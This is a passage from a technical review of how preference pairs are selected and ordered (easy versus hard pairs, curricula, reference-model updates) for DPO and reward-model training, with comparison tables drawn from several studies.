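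Real scorers make mistakes, which makes all comparisons between easy and hard pairs less reliable. *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?* (Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues) removes this problem by assuming an oracle, a reward model whose scores count as the truth. Pairs with wide score gaps consistently gave better results than pairs with narrow ones, most clearly for small models, and the advantage remained when the reward estimates were noisy. Training on the easiest 20% of pairs often matched or beat training on the full dataset, with a fifth of the compute. If the oracle also decides which response counts as better, labels that contradict the scores cannot explain this result, so it is stronger evidence that near-ties themselves are less useful for training.

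Wibisono and colleagues ran experiments on reward models, DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that scores several responses to a prompt relative to one another. *Hard Examples Are All You Need* reports the opposite for GRPO, with the largest gains, up to 47%, from the hardest examples. But it measures difficulty by how the base model performs over several attempts at an example, not by how close two responses are in quality. A problem can be hard in this sense even when its right and wrong answers differ greatly in quality.

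### The case for the hardest tenth

Qi and colleagues kept the 10% of pairs with the smallest implicit gaps. They trained a 2-billion-parameter reward model and, with DPO, an 8-billion-parameter language model on each of four datasets. One of the datasets, SHP, has 385,000 pairs labeled by people. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench for the reward models and the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 for the language models.

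| Dataset | Reward model: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs | DPO: hardest 10% | Random 10% | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP | 70.6% | 68.8% | 70.1% | 17.9% | 16.6% | 17.8% |
| Skywork | 75.9% | 71.9% | 78.1% | 20.6% | 19.6% | 18.1% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3% | 70.2% | 73.9% | 18.4% | 17.5% | 18.4% |
| RLHFlow | 75.2% | 73.9% | 75.6% | 19.9% | 18.6% | 18.7% |

The hardest tenth of the pairs beat a random tenth every time. On Anthropic's human-labelled data, it also gave a more accurate reward model (70.5% against 68.0%), close to the 71.1% reached with all the pairs. On SHP, results were best with 10% to 15% of the pairs, and using only 5% lowered accuracy to 62.8%.

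The advantage of hard pairs is sometimes modest. The DPO gains over random pairs are about one point, and with 805 test prompts a win rate near 18% has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, so the gains are credible only because they are consistent across datasets. Reward models trained on the full set still beat those trained on the hardest tenth on three of the four datasets, and they did better on reasoning in all four, by 22 points on Skywork. Length accounts for some of the remaining advantage. On Skywork, training on the longest tenth of pairs beat random selection by 1.1 points, compared with 4.0 points for the hardest tenth.

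Qi and colleagues rank pairs starting with the most negative gaps, so they are probably wrong to describe their selection as boundary cases, on which the model is unsure. If the scoring model disagrees with more than 10% of the labels, every pair in the selected tenth has a negative gap, and none was chosen for having a gap close to zero.

The results of Qi and colleagues are hard to reconcile with those of Deng and colleagues, who found that much the same kind of pair ruined training on UltraFeedback. The different scoring models may explain the conflict. Deng and colleagues trained theirs briefly on 2,000 pairs from the same dataset, so a strongly negative gap meant that the label conflicted with the dataset's usual pattern. Qi and colleagues used a fully trained 8-billion-parameter model, whose disagreements with the labels could reflect its own training. This explanation is a guess, since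 neither group tried the other's scoring model.

Qi and colleagues' comparison with Gao and colleagues' method does not settle the question either. They kept only 10% of the pairs under that method, whereas Gao and colleagues kept 50% and had found that keeping a very small share leaves the model with only the simplest examples. Qi and colleagues also describe the method as favouring large model margins and low reward-model uncertainty, which is not how the original paper ranks pairs. Apart from this version, none of their baselines deliberately kept easy pairs, and they did not test pairs from the opposite end of their own ranking.

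### Clear to a judge but new to the model

A pair can be obvious to a careful reader even when the model has not learned it, as with the two addition problems discussed earlier. Such pairs have wide outside gaps and small implicit gaps, so both sides of the debate have a reason to favor them.

Huang and colleagues built their alignment potential score around this idea. Suppose three pairs have outside gaps of 4, 4 and 0.3, and the model's implicit gaps are 3.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Choosing two pairs by widest outside gap selects the first two, and choosing by smallest implicit gap selects the last two. Alignment potential, the outside gap minus the implicit one, gives the three pairs 0.5, 3.8 and 0.2. The second pair ranks first because the judge scores its two responses far apart but the model barely separates them.

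The reasoning comes from the derivation of DPO, in which a perfectly trained model's implicit gap equals the gap in the true reward. Before training is complete, the difference between the two gaps therefore measures how much the model has left to learn. Huang and colleagues proved that always choosing the pair with the largest difference takes less than half as many steps as choosing pairs at random. The proof assumes exact rewards and treats every response separately, whereas a real language model learns from imperfect scores and generalises from one response to another.

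The score was tested by keeping the top 40% of about 60,000 pairs for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. Selecting pairs with a wide outside gap beat random selection, as did selecting pairs with a small implicit gap. Combining the two criteria worked best, beating random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points on length-adjusted AlpacaEval 2 and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard.

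Deng and colleagues also combine the two gaps, but they prefer pairs where both are wide. They use the implicit gap as a second check on the label, and compute it with a small model that has already had some preference training. Huang and colleagues compute it with the model they are about to train, so a wide gap means that the model has little left to learn from the pair.

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, select prompts and not pairs. They generate several responses to a prompt $x$, use a reward model to estimate the probability $p$ that each would beat each other one, and compute

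$$\text{PVar}(x) = \operatorname{Var}\big[\,p(x; y_i, y_j)\,\big]$$

With only two responses, this is $(p-0.5)^2$, which is 0.002 when the gap is 0.2 and rises to 0.2 when the gap is 3. A question like "Are you an AI assistant?" scores low because the answers are all alike, while a request for help with hacking scores high because some responses are refusals and others give the help.

Their theorem states that a prompt's DPO update can be no larger than a constant times the cube root of this variance, measured with the model's own implicit rewards. But all implicit rewards are zero at the start of DPO, so the variance is zero and the theorem would rule out any update. A second version uses the outside reward model and adds a term for its distance from the implicit rewards. That term can be large early in training, which makes the limit on the update loose. Because both versions set only an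 upper limit, they can show that a low-variance prompt may not be useful, but not that a high-variance prompt is.

In experiments by Guo and colleagues, which used reward-model labels on four datasets, training on high-variance prompts gave better models than training on random or low-variance ones. Selecting prompts by variance also worked better than selecting by reward gap, even when the reward model had only 1 billion parameters. On UltraFeedback's original labels, training on the 10% of prompts with the highest variance gave better results than training on the full set. Those labels come from a language model's ratings, although Guo and colleagues call them human.

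Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, asked more directly what each pair does for the model. They measured whether an update on a training pair $d$ points in the same direction as an update on a separate validation set:

$$\text{influence}(d) = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{val}} \cdot \nabla_\theta \ell(d)$$

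The researchers split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. With the lowest third, the models began to favour the rejected responses in a test set. With the highest third, the average gap between preferred and rejected test responses kept widening, but the test loss soon rose because a few pairs had very large gaps while many others got worse. Only the middle third steadily improved both the average gap and the loss.

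Computing influence for those 5,000 pairs took about ten hours on a 1-billion-parameter model. Zhang and colleagues replaced it with two scores that together took five minutes to compute. The first is the implicit gap, and the second is how much lower the pair's loss is for a copy of the model trained on the validation set. They keep only pairs that fall in the middle range on both scores, which removes pairs that the model has already learned well and those that it strongly contradicts.

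This selection kept 52–64% of the training pairs, depending on the model. Llama-3.1-8B trained on them had an 87.1% win rate over the starting model on AlpacaEval prompts, compared with 78.4% when trained on all the pairs and 83.8% on pairs chosen by an outside reward model. Alignment potential reached 80.9%. With Qwen3-8B the two methods were nearly level, at 71.5% and 71.1%, so how they compare depends on the model.

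Training only on the pairs that the method dropped still gave Llama-3.1-8B a 61.2% win rate over its starting point, so most of those pairs were of little use but not harmful. The chosen pairs also overlapped more between models of the same family than between models of different families, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that a model does best with its own ranking.

### What carries over to human near-ties

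The table compares the experiments. Most used an AI judge to label the pairs, and all used a model to determine which pairs were hard.

| Study | Difficulty score | Source of labels | Size of trained models (parameters) | Main evaluation | What did best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | Validation loss | AI judges | 3–14 billion | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Easiest 50–81% |
| Lin and colleagues | Reward-model gap, without its sign | People | 3–7 billion | GPT-4, on HH-RLHF prompts | Widest 40–60% |
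| Deng and colleagues | Outside and implicit gaps | People and AI judges | 3–14 billion | GPT-4, AlpacaEval 2 | Pairs with both gaps wide |
| Wibisono and colleagues | Oracle reward gap | Oracle setting | Several sizes | Easy pairs against hard pairs and the full set | Wide gaps |
| Qi and colleagues | Signed implicit gap | People and AI judges | 2 and 8 billion | RewardBench, AlpacaEval 2 | Lowest 10–15% |
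| Huang and colleagues | Outside gap minus implicit gap | Reward model | 8–9 billion | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | Highest 40% |
| Guo and colleagues | Variance of preferences for a prompt | Reward model and AI judge | Several models | AlpacaEval 2, Arena-Hard | High-variance prompts |
| Zhang and colleagues | Loss difference and implicit gap | AI judge | 0.4–8 billion | AI judge, against the starting model | Middle 52–64% |

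A reward model that labels pairs by its own scores picks the same side every time, even when the scores differ by only 0.2 and people would split almost evenly. Its labels for near-ties can therefore contain its biases but not the random errors that people make. Experiments on such data probably overstate how much a model can learn from near-ties labeled by people. If near-ties add little in these experiments, they should add even less when the labels come from people.

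The evidence from human labels agrees, but it is weak. On the two human-labelled datasets that Deng and colleagues tested, training on near-ties gave win rates 3 to 8 points lower than training on random pairs. Each win rate comes from 400 prompts and has a standard error of about 2 points. Contradicted labels did much more damage, so a team with human data has more to gain from finding them than from removing every near-tie.

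None of these studies had people judge a pair twice, so pairs that the scoring model scored almost equally may not have been hard for the annotators to tell apart. The most direct evidence on human uncertainty still comes from Stiennon and colleagues, who found that leaving out low-confidence labels made the reward model less accurate.

That result fits a difference between separate reward models and DPO. In Qi and colleagues' tests, training on the full dataset gave a more accurate reward model than training on the hardest tenth in four of five cases, and Lin and colleagues saw no gain in accuracy from dropping close pairs. The clear improvements from leaving pairs out are mostly in the final language model, with Wibisono and colleagues' reward-model results the main exception. The case for discarding near-ties is therefore weak for a team training a reward model on human labels. Methods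 such as MixDPO keep near-ties but train on them differently.

Discarding human data based on validation loss alone is risky, because wrongly labelled pairs and clear pairs that the model hasn't learned both have high loss. If several annotators agree firmly on a pair that the model gets wrong, the label is probably correct, and the pair may be worth keeping for a larger model. Gao and colleagues found that the best share of pairs to keep rose with model size up to 14 billion parameters, so a 50% cut-off that suits a 7-billion-parameter model could discard data that would help a much larger one.

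## Does easy-to-hard order help when a language model is trained directly on the pairs?

Easy-to-hard order probably helps DPO a little, but most DPO curricula with large reported gains also replace the reference model partway through training, add extra pairs for each prompt, or train more on easy pairs. Gao and colleagues found that training on the easy half of UltraFeedback worked about equally well whether the pairs were sorted or shuffled, which suggests that order alone has little effect.

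### Training in stages

Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*, introduced Curri-DPO, the method mentioned earlier that ranks four responses to each prompt. It trains in three stages:

1. Train with DPO on pairs of the best response and the worst.
2. Make the resulting model the new reference model, and train on the best response against the third-best.
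3. Update the reference model again, and train on the best response against the second-best.

They used the method to train Zephyr-7B on 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, with ratings from GPT-4, and Mistral-7B on 5,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, with human ratings. GPT-4 judged the results. MT-Bench scores answers from 1 to 10, and the other tests give a win rate over the same model before DPO, counting a tie as half a win. Each cell below gives Zephyr's result first and Mistral's second.

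| Training | MT-Bench | WizardLM questions | Held-out prompts from the same dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best against worst only | 7.08 / 5.32 | 83.4% / 69.5% | 82.9% / 67.4% |
| All three sets of pairs, shuffled | 6.91 / 5.44 | 74.7% / 65.2% | 79.3% / 62.4% |
| Three stages, fixed reference | 6.94 / 5.36 | 81.6% / 68.0% | 83.2% / 68.2% |
| Three stages, updated reference | 7.43 / 5.71 | 87.1% / 81.8% | 87.9% / 75.9% |

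The full method, in the last row, beats ordinary DPO on best-against-worst pairs, but it also uses three times as many pairs. The two middle rows use the same pairs as the full method but keep the original reference model. Of these two runs, the one trained in stages had win rates 3 to 7 points higher and nearly the same MT-Bench scores. Updating the reference model added another 5 to 14 points to the win rates and 0.35 to 0.49 to the MT-Bench scores. With a fixed reference model, the staged run scored about the same as training on the best-against-worst pairs alone, so the harder pairs added little until the reference model was updated.

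Even the middle rows may differ in more than order. The shuffled run made three passes over the pooled pairs, whereas Pattnaik and colleagues describe the staged runs as using one set of pairs per epoch, so the number of updates may differ. They also tried a single run without stages, which did no better than the shuffled run on Zephyr's win rates. The paper describes this run as ordered in one place and randomly batched in another, so it is unclear whether the result counts against ordering.

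In the paper's most direct test of order, Tulu, a 13-billion-parameter model, was trained on the hardest pairs first and the easiest last, the reverse of Curri-DPO. Its win rate was 70.6% on the WizardLM questions and 66.1% on UltraFeedback prompts, compared with 76.1% and 69.4% for Curri-DPO. The reversed run also did slightly worse than DPO trained on best-against-worst pairs, which reached 71.7% and 68.1%. These results favour starting with easy pairs, but they come from one model.

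The paper's figures also suggest that results can vary by more than these differences. The first stage of Curri-DPO should be identical to ordinary DPO on best-against-worst pairs, and so should the first stage of a longer variant that goes on to use all six possible pairs per prompt. Yet Zephyr's reported win rates on UltraFeedback prompts after this step are 77.2%, 82.9% and 82.1%. Unless the training lengths differed, win rates can vary by nearly 6 points with no change in the method, while the reversal changed Tulu's corresponding win rate by only 3.3 points.

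### What a new reference model does by itself

Updating the reference model changes DPO even if the pairs stay in random order. When the current model becomes the reference, all implicit rewards and the gaps between them return to zero. For a pair whose gap had reached 3, this raises the update weight from 0.05 to 0.5. The model therefore again learns quickly from pairs it already ranked correctly.

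A new reference also loosens the restriction on how far the model can drift. Ideally, as noted earlier, one round of DPO multiplies starting probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. If $K$ stages each start from the previous result and learn the same reward, the final model is

$$\pi^{(K)}(y\mid x) \propto \pi^{(0)}(y\mid x)\, e^{K r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $\pi^{(0)}$ is the starting model and $\pi^{(K)}$ is the model after the last stage. Three stages with $\beta = 0.1$ would then produce the same model as a single stage with $\beta = 0.033$. Real training stops well short of this ideal, but the calculation suggests ordinary DPO with a smaller $\beta$ as a simple control for any staged curriculum.

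Li and Zhang's *2D-Curri-DPO* (2025) changes both the order of the pairs and the rule for updating the reference model. They sort pairs by the gap between the two responses' ratings and by the difficulty of the prompt. To measure prompt difficulty, they have the starting model write ten responses and use another language model to compute each response's perplexity, which is higher when the text is harder to predict. A prompt counts as hard when the perplexities vary widely. They divide each measure into thirds, which gives a grid of nine cells, and train the model on one cell at a time.

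A pair about a simple equation and a pair about a difficult proof can have equal rating gaps, so Curri-DPO would treat them alike, but the grid puts them in different cells. Li and Zhang compared four routes through the cells. Two cover every level of one difficulty measure before moving up a level on the other, and two increase both together. The method updates the reference model only when the current model has drifted far enough from it, and mixes some pairs from the previous cell into the start of each stage.

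The experiments used the datasets and 7-billion-parameter models of the Curri-DPO study, with three seeds. For Zephyr, the best route scored 7.71 on MT-Bench, and the other three scored between 7.52 and 7.68. With the same reference rule, a curriculum based only on rating gaps scored 7.45, and one based only on prompt difficulty scored 7.25. For Mistral, the best route scored 5.92, compared with 5.73 for rating gaps alone.

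Comparing the four routes is close to a test of order, because all four use the same cells and the same reference rule. The best and worst routes differ by 0.19, which is small but larger than the standard deviations of 0.03 to 0.05. However, all four routes start with the easiest cell and end with the hardest, so the comparison shows only that some easy-to-hard routes work better than others. Keeping the starting model as the reference throughout had a larger effect, lowering the best score from 7.71 to 7.40. Updating the reference after every stage gave 7.62.

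Li and Zhang's comparisons with ordinary DPO are much less reliable. All four of their ordinary DPO scores for Mistral match those that Pattnaik and colleagues published, even though the two papers report different sizes for one of the test sets (500 prompts in Li and Zhang, 242 in Pattnaik and colleagues). Li and Zhang probably copied these scores instead of training the baseline again.

For Zephyr, two of the four scores match those in the earlier paper and two are lower. On Vicuna Bench, a set of 80 questions, ordinary DPO has a win rate of 83.5% in the new paper and 93.2% in the earlier one. The new curriculum's 92.1% is higher than the new paper's figure for ordinary DPO but lower than the earlier paper's. Li and Zhang also label a set of reasoning scores "hypothesized", so these cannot serve as evidence.

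### How much each pair counts

A curriculum can also change how often the model sees each pair. Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues (2024), in *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models*, used a curriculum to train image generators. A reward model scores the images generated for each prompt, and pairs of images are sorted into five groups by the difference in their scores. Training starts with the group that has the widest gaps and adds the next group every 400 steps, drawing pairs at random from all the groups added so far. All five groups are included from step 1,600 until training ends at step 10,000, so the last 84% of training is in random order.

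The experiments used Stable Diffusion and the Latent Consistency Model, a faster model derived from it. Three reward models scored how well each image matched its prompt, how attractive it was and how much people would probably like it. The setup avoids several of the problems with Curri-DPO because ordinary DPO ran for the same number of steps and both methods used a constant learning rate and a fixed reference model. The curriculum's average score over three runs was higher than DPO's in all 12 comparisons, which covered two sets of prompts.

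The size of the gain varied a lot. On prompts about animals, the Latent Consistency Model's predicted human preference score rose from 0.291 before training to 0.299 with DPO and 0.324 with the curriculum. Its prompt-matching score rose from 0.724 to 0.750 with DPO and 0.755 with the curriculum, a difference between the two methods of about one standard deviation.

Nine people also rated images from 1 to 5. For the Latent Consistency Model, the average rating for matching the prompt was 3.44 with the curriculum and 2.85 with ordinary DPO. For Stable Diffusion, the rating for attractiveness was 3.66 with the curriculum and 2.91 with ordinary DPO, but ordinary DPO had lowered that rating from the original model's 3.51.

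These gains may not come from the order, because the growing pool also trains the model more often on easy pairs. If the five groups cover equal ranges of rank difference, as in the published algorithm, the easiest group contains only about 4% of the pairs. The model trains only on this group for the first 400 steps and continues to draw from it in every later stage, so the group receives about 9% of all updates. Croitoru and colleagues grouped pairs by score in their experiments, so the exact figure will differ. They also describe excluding pairs with very small gaps. If the DPO baseline kept those pairs, the two methods also differed in which pairs they trained on.

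*Curriculum-DPO++* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2026) also enlarges the trainable part of the model as harder pairs arrive. On one set of prompts, Stable Diffusion's score for attractiveness was 5.62 with DPO, 5.71 with the original curriculum and 5.88 with the growing model. Growing the model added about twice as much to the score as the original curriculum had, but every version in that ablation used the same data order, so the ablation does not test ordering.

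The square-root schedule, which comes from work on machine translation, shifts practice towards easy pairs much more strongly. It gives each pair a difficulty $d$ from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, according to its rank. At step $t$ out of $T$, the model may draw only from pairs with $d \le c(t)$, where

$$c(t) = \sqrt{(1-c_0^2)\,\frac{t}{T} + c_0^2}$$

and $c_0$ is the share of pairs available at the start. With $c_0 = 0.01$, the pool holds the easiest 1% at first, about half of the pairs after a quarter of the steps, and about 71% halfway through. The aim is to add harder pairs more and more slowly, so that the model has time to absorb each addition.

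If the model draws uniformly from the pool, the schedule determines how often it uses each pair. A pair of difficulty $d$ becomes available when $c(t)$ reaches $d$, and from then on its chance of being drawn is proportional to $1/c(t)$. Ignoring the small $c_0$, we have $t/T = c^2$, so the pair's use relative to the average is

$$w(d) = \int_d^1 \frac{1}{c}\,2c\,dc = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs therefore receive twice the average number of updates, and the hardest receive almost none. The easiest half gets 75% of the updates and the hardest tenth gets 1%. Every pair eventually becomes available, but training this way is close to discarding the hardest ones. In several experiments in the previous section, discarding the hardest pairs improved DPO whatever the order.

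A falling learning rate can have a similar effect. Pattnaik and colleagues raise the rate during the first tenth of the steps and then lower it linearly. If it ends at zero, the rate averages 76% of its peak over the first third of a single run and 19% over the last third. An easy-to-hard run would then weight each update on the easy third about four times as heavily as one on the hard third, and a hard-to-easy run would do the reverse. Restarting the schedule at each stage would instead give every third an average of 50%. Hard pairs presented last can therefore get less weight in a single run than in a staged one.

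### Separating the parts of Staged-Competence

Kumar and colleagues' Staged-Competence method combines stages, reference updates and the square-root schedule. It ranks pairs by the similarity score described earlier, which compares the model's own answer with the two responses, and splits the ranking into three equal buckets. The model trains on the buckets from easiest to hardest, with a new reference model for each. Within a bucket, the square-root schedule controls which pairs are available.

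The training data combines two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF. A language-model judge kept only the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the preferred response was unsafe in 82% of pairs, because annotators had only marked which response was safer. All the methods used the filtered data, so the filtering does not explain the differences between them.

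Kumar and colleagues started with three models whose built-in safety training had already been removed. They trained each with five methods and three seeds, using the same peak learning rate and $\beta$. The table shows how often the models gave harmful responses to prompts unlike those in training, averaged over three benchmarks.

| Method | Order of pairs | Reference | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
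|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | Random | Fixed | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
| Sequential | Sorted, easy to hard | Fixed | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Square-root schedule | Growing pool | Fixed | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Curri-DPO | Three buckets, random within each | Updated | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | Three buckets, growing pool within each | Updated | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

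Staged-Competence lowered the average by 13.6 percentage points, while sorting the pairs without any other change lowered it by 4.2 points. The sorted runs produced fewer harmful responses than ordinary DPO on all nine combinations of model and benchmark, though the three benchmarks for a given model are not independent. The evidence is weakest for Qwen, where the average fell by 3.7 points and ordinary DPO's standard deviation across seeds was between 5 and 10 points on each benchmark.

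Comparing the other four methods separates the effect of the growing pool from that of the stages. Adding the growing pool lowered the harmful response rate by 9.6 points with one stage and by 9.1 points with three. Adding stages and reference updates lowered it by 4.5 points without the growing pool and by 4.0 points with it. The growing pool therefore accounts for about two thirds of the total gain.

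By the calculation above, the growing pool also gives most of the training updates to easier pairs. Sequential training uses every pair equally often and gained less than half as much as the single-stage pool, so the extra updates on easy pairs may explain much of the difference. The skew toward easier pairs is smaller in Staged-Competence because the hardest third of the data still receives a third of the updates, though the hardest pairs within that third get very few.

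Each of the three stages used a new bucket of pairs, ordered from easy to hard, and a new reference model, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of the two changes. During training, the gap in log-probability between safe and unsafe responses jumped at the start of each stage. Kumar and colleagues take these jumps as evidence that each new level of difficulty provides a fresh training signal. But resetting the reference model should cause similar jumps even if the pairs were split into three buckets at random.

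Other results also suggest that the method pushes the model further from its starting point. On held-out pairs, the final gap in log-probability was about 2.5 times as wide as with ordinary DPO, but the share of pairs ranked correctly rose by only 1 to 3 points. Sorting and the single-stage growing pool left that share almost unchanged. Yi's output began to get worse with five epochs per stage, so the researchers used four, and this is the only case where the number of updates differs. Staged-Competence also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 0.9 to 3.0 points.

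The safety gain itself is fairly convincing. Across five kinds of attempts to bypass the models' safety training, the average success rate fell from 37.4% to 20.9%, while refusals of harmless requests stayed close to zero. The judge that scored the responses agreed with human labels on 93% of 200 sampled responses, and nearly all its errors were harmful responses it labeled safe.

Kumar and colleagues emphasise that the method helped most on types of harm that were rare in training. The harmful response rate fell from 29.7% to 7.5% on rare types and from 16.5% to 4.4% on common ones. In relative terms, though, the reductions are almost the same, at 75% and 73%.

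Further experiments compared only the full method with ordinary DPO, using a single run per setting. With Qwen models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the reductions were about 2, 13 and 29 points. On a separate dataset of 45,175 pairs, the harmful response rate fell from 58.5% to 23.2% for Qwen and from 72.2% to 65.6% for Llama. The full method therefore works in more settings, but these runs do not measure how much of the benefit comes from order.

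### What a clean test of order requires

A test that isolates order should change only the sequence:

1. Every run uses the same pairs, and uses each pair the same number of times.
2. Every run has the same number of updates and the same learning-rate schedule. A constant rate is best, because a falling one gives less weight to whatever comes last.
3. The reference model either stays fixed in every run or changes at the same steps.
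4. The pairs appear from easy to hard, from hard to easy and in several random orders.
5. Each order has several seeds, and the final test plays no part in choosing the settings.

The first condition needs extra care with a growing pool. Researchers could record every pair the curriculum draws, then train another model on the same draws in shuffled order. If the shuffled run did as well, the benefit would have come from the extra training on easy pairs. MixDPO, discussed later, raises a similar difficulty because it combines easy-to-hard order with a different treatment of hard pairs.

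The table lists the comparison in each study that comes nearest to these conditions.

| Comparison | What it holds constant | What may still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, sorted against random | Pairs, updates, fixed reference; three seeds | Weight on hard pairs, if the learning rate fell |
| Croitoru and colleagues, growing pool against random | Updates, constant learning rate, fixed reference; three runs | Practice on easy pairs, and possibly the exclusion of very close ones |
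| Pattnaik and colleagues, easy first against hard first | The three sets of pairs | Chance variation between runs |
| Li and Zhang, four routes through the grid | Cells and reference rule; three seeds | Timing of reference updates, which depends on drift |

The 4.2-point reduction in the sorted run by Kumar and colleagues is the best available estimate of what order alone adds for language models. The estimate applies to safety training with one difficulty score. The study has no hard-to-easy run, so it is unclear whether starting with easy pairs matters or whether any grouping of similar pairs would help.

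Kumar and colleagues' data could be used for two additional, inexpensive training runs. One would train on the pairs sorted from hard to easy, with a fixed reference model. The other would assign the pairs to three stages at random and update the reference model as Curri-DPO does. If the random stages also lowered the harmful response rate to about 19%, the benefit of Curri-DPO's stages in their experiment would come from the reference updates or the restarts between stages, and that part of the method would not need the difficulty ranking.

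## Does easy-to-hard order improve a separate reward model?

Easy-to-hard order probably improves a separate reward model, but by less than the largest reported gains, which come from methods that also create new pairs or may leave some pairs out. When researchers only sorted the pairs, accuracy rose by about 7 points in one study, and the resulting language model's win rate rose by an average of 1 to 3 points in another. These experiments avoid one problem with the DPO curricula because a separate reward model has no reference model to update between stages.

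### Curriculum-RLAIF

In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a language model labels the pairs that train the reward model. *Curriculum-RLAIF* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) first checked whether AI labels are worse on pairs that people find hard, using 500 comparisons at each of four levels of human confidence from the OpenAI summarisation data of Stiennon and colleagues. As people's confidence fell, Llama-3.3-70B matched the human labels less often, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on AI labels also got worse. The score gaps from a separate 70-billion-parameter reward model narrowed too. This links a separate model's score gaps to how sure people felt, but not to whether they would make the same choice again.

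Errors in the human labels may account for part of the fall in accuracy. Suppose the AI judge is right 90% of the time on every pair. If people are right 95% of the time on confident pairs and 60% on doubtful ones, and their errors are independent of the judge's, the judge will agree with them 86% and 58% of the time. Its measured accuracy would be 28 points lower on doubtful pairs, even though its true accuracy is the same on both.

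Lin, Li and colleagues then created pairs whose difficulty they could predict, instead of scoring existing ones. They instructed the base model to write a clearly good or clearly bad response, or gave it only the prompt. For a complaint about a neighbour's loud music, a good response sympathises about the lost sleep, and a bad one swears. The reward model sees four kinds of pair in turn, each built from a quarter of the prompts:

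| Stage | Kind of pair | Preferred response | Rejected response | Source of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contrastive | Instructed to be good | Instructed to be bad | The instructions |
| 2 | Bridging | Ordinary | Instructed to be bad | The instructions |
| 3 | Bridging | Instructed to be good | Ordinary | The instructions |
| 4 | Random | One of two ordinary responses | The other one | Llama-3.3-70B |

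Only the last stage needs an annotator, which cuts labelling by three quarters. The assumed labels are sometimes wrong. GPT-4o preferred the supposedly worse response in 11–15% of bridging pairs from a 2-billion-parameter model, 4–9% from an 8-billion-parameter model and 1–3% from a 32-billion-parameter model.

Each finished reward model then guided reinforcement learning on the base model, and GPT-4o compared the resulting model with the base model on 1,000 prompts. Over five runs, Llama-3-8B trained with the easy-to-hard reward model won 93% of comparisons on harmlessness, 95% on helpfulness and 92% on summarisation. With conventional RLAIF, which uses only random pairs, the figures were 88%, 90% and 85%.

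### New pairs or a new order?

The conventional baseline differs from Curriculum-RLAIF in both its pairs and their order, and further runs help to separate the effects of the two. Each cell below gives the percentage win rates for harmlessness, helpfulness and summarisation, and the last column gives the average of all nine rates in the row.

| Pairs and order | Gemma, 2 billion | Llama, 8 billion | Qwen, 32 billion | Average |
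|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pairs, conventional training | 83 / 86 / 80 | 88 / 90 / 85 | 91 / 93 / 90 | 87.3 |
| Random pairs, sorted by an outside reward model | 88 / 87 / 86 | 85 / 87 / 89 | 90 / 91 / 93 | 88.4 |
| Random pairs, sorted by implicit reward | 86 / 85 / 82 | 90 / 90 / 87 | 94 / 93 / 91 | 88.7 |
| Random pairs, sorted by the reward model in training | 90 / 88 / 85 | 89 / 91 / 90 | 93 / 94 / 92 | 90.2 |
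| All four kinds, sorted by the reward model in training | 93 / 91 / 88 | 91 / 93 / 95 | 94 / 96 / 94 | 92.8 |
| All four kinds, in the planned stages | 92 / 93 / 88 | 93 / 95 / 92 | 96 / 97 / 95 | 93.4 |
| All four kinds, stages in shuffled order | 85 / 85 / 82 | 86 / 87 / 85 | 90 / 91 / 88 | 86.6 |
| All four kinds, stages in reverse | 82 / 81 / 75 | 80 / 82 / 81 | 89 / 91 / 87 | 83.1 |

The first four rows are the fairest test of order, because they all use the same kind and number of pairs. Sorting raised the average by 1.1 to 2.9 points, depending on what scored the difficulty. Sorting by the reward model's own scores raised the win rate in all nine comparisons, while sorting by the outside model's scores lowered it in four. Most of these figures have standard deviations of 1 to 3 points across runs, so a one-point difference in a single cell is weak evidence.

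Adding the contrastive and bridging pairs, with the same sorting method, raised the average by another 2.6 points. Order and new pairs therefore contribute about equally to the improvement. The planned stages did about as well as sorting by score and used less compute. Sorting by the reward model being trained requires rescoring the remaining pairs before each stage, which adds up to 2.25 passes over the data.

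Order appears to have a much larger effect in the last three rows. The planned sequence beat the shuffled one by about 7 points and the reversed one by about 10. However, Lin, Li and colleagues shuffled whole stages, not individual pairs, so the reward model still saw one kind of pair at a time. They did not train on all four kinds mixed at random, the usual alternative to a curriculum. They also give no error bars for the shuffled and reversed orders.

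The kind of pair that comes last in training could explain much of this gap. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score ordinary responses, and the planned sequence ends with these in stage 4. The reversed sequence ends with responses that the base model deliberately wrote to be good or bad, so the reward model may partly forget what it learned from ordinary ones. Mixing the first three kinds of pairs and keeping the random pairs for last would test this. If that run also reached about 93%, the order of the first three stages would not matter.

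The study also measured the reward models' accuracy against human labels. For Llama-3-8B, accuracy rose from 71% to 77% on harmlessness, from 76% to 81% on helpfulness and from 82% to 89% on summarisation. The gains on summaries were largest where people had been least confident. But this comparison is between conventional RLAIF and the full method, so it does not show how much of the gain came from the ordering.

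### Sorting human-labelled pairs

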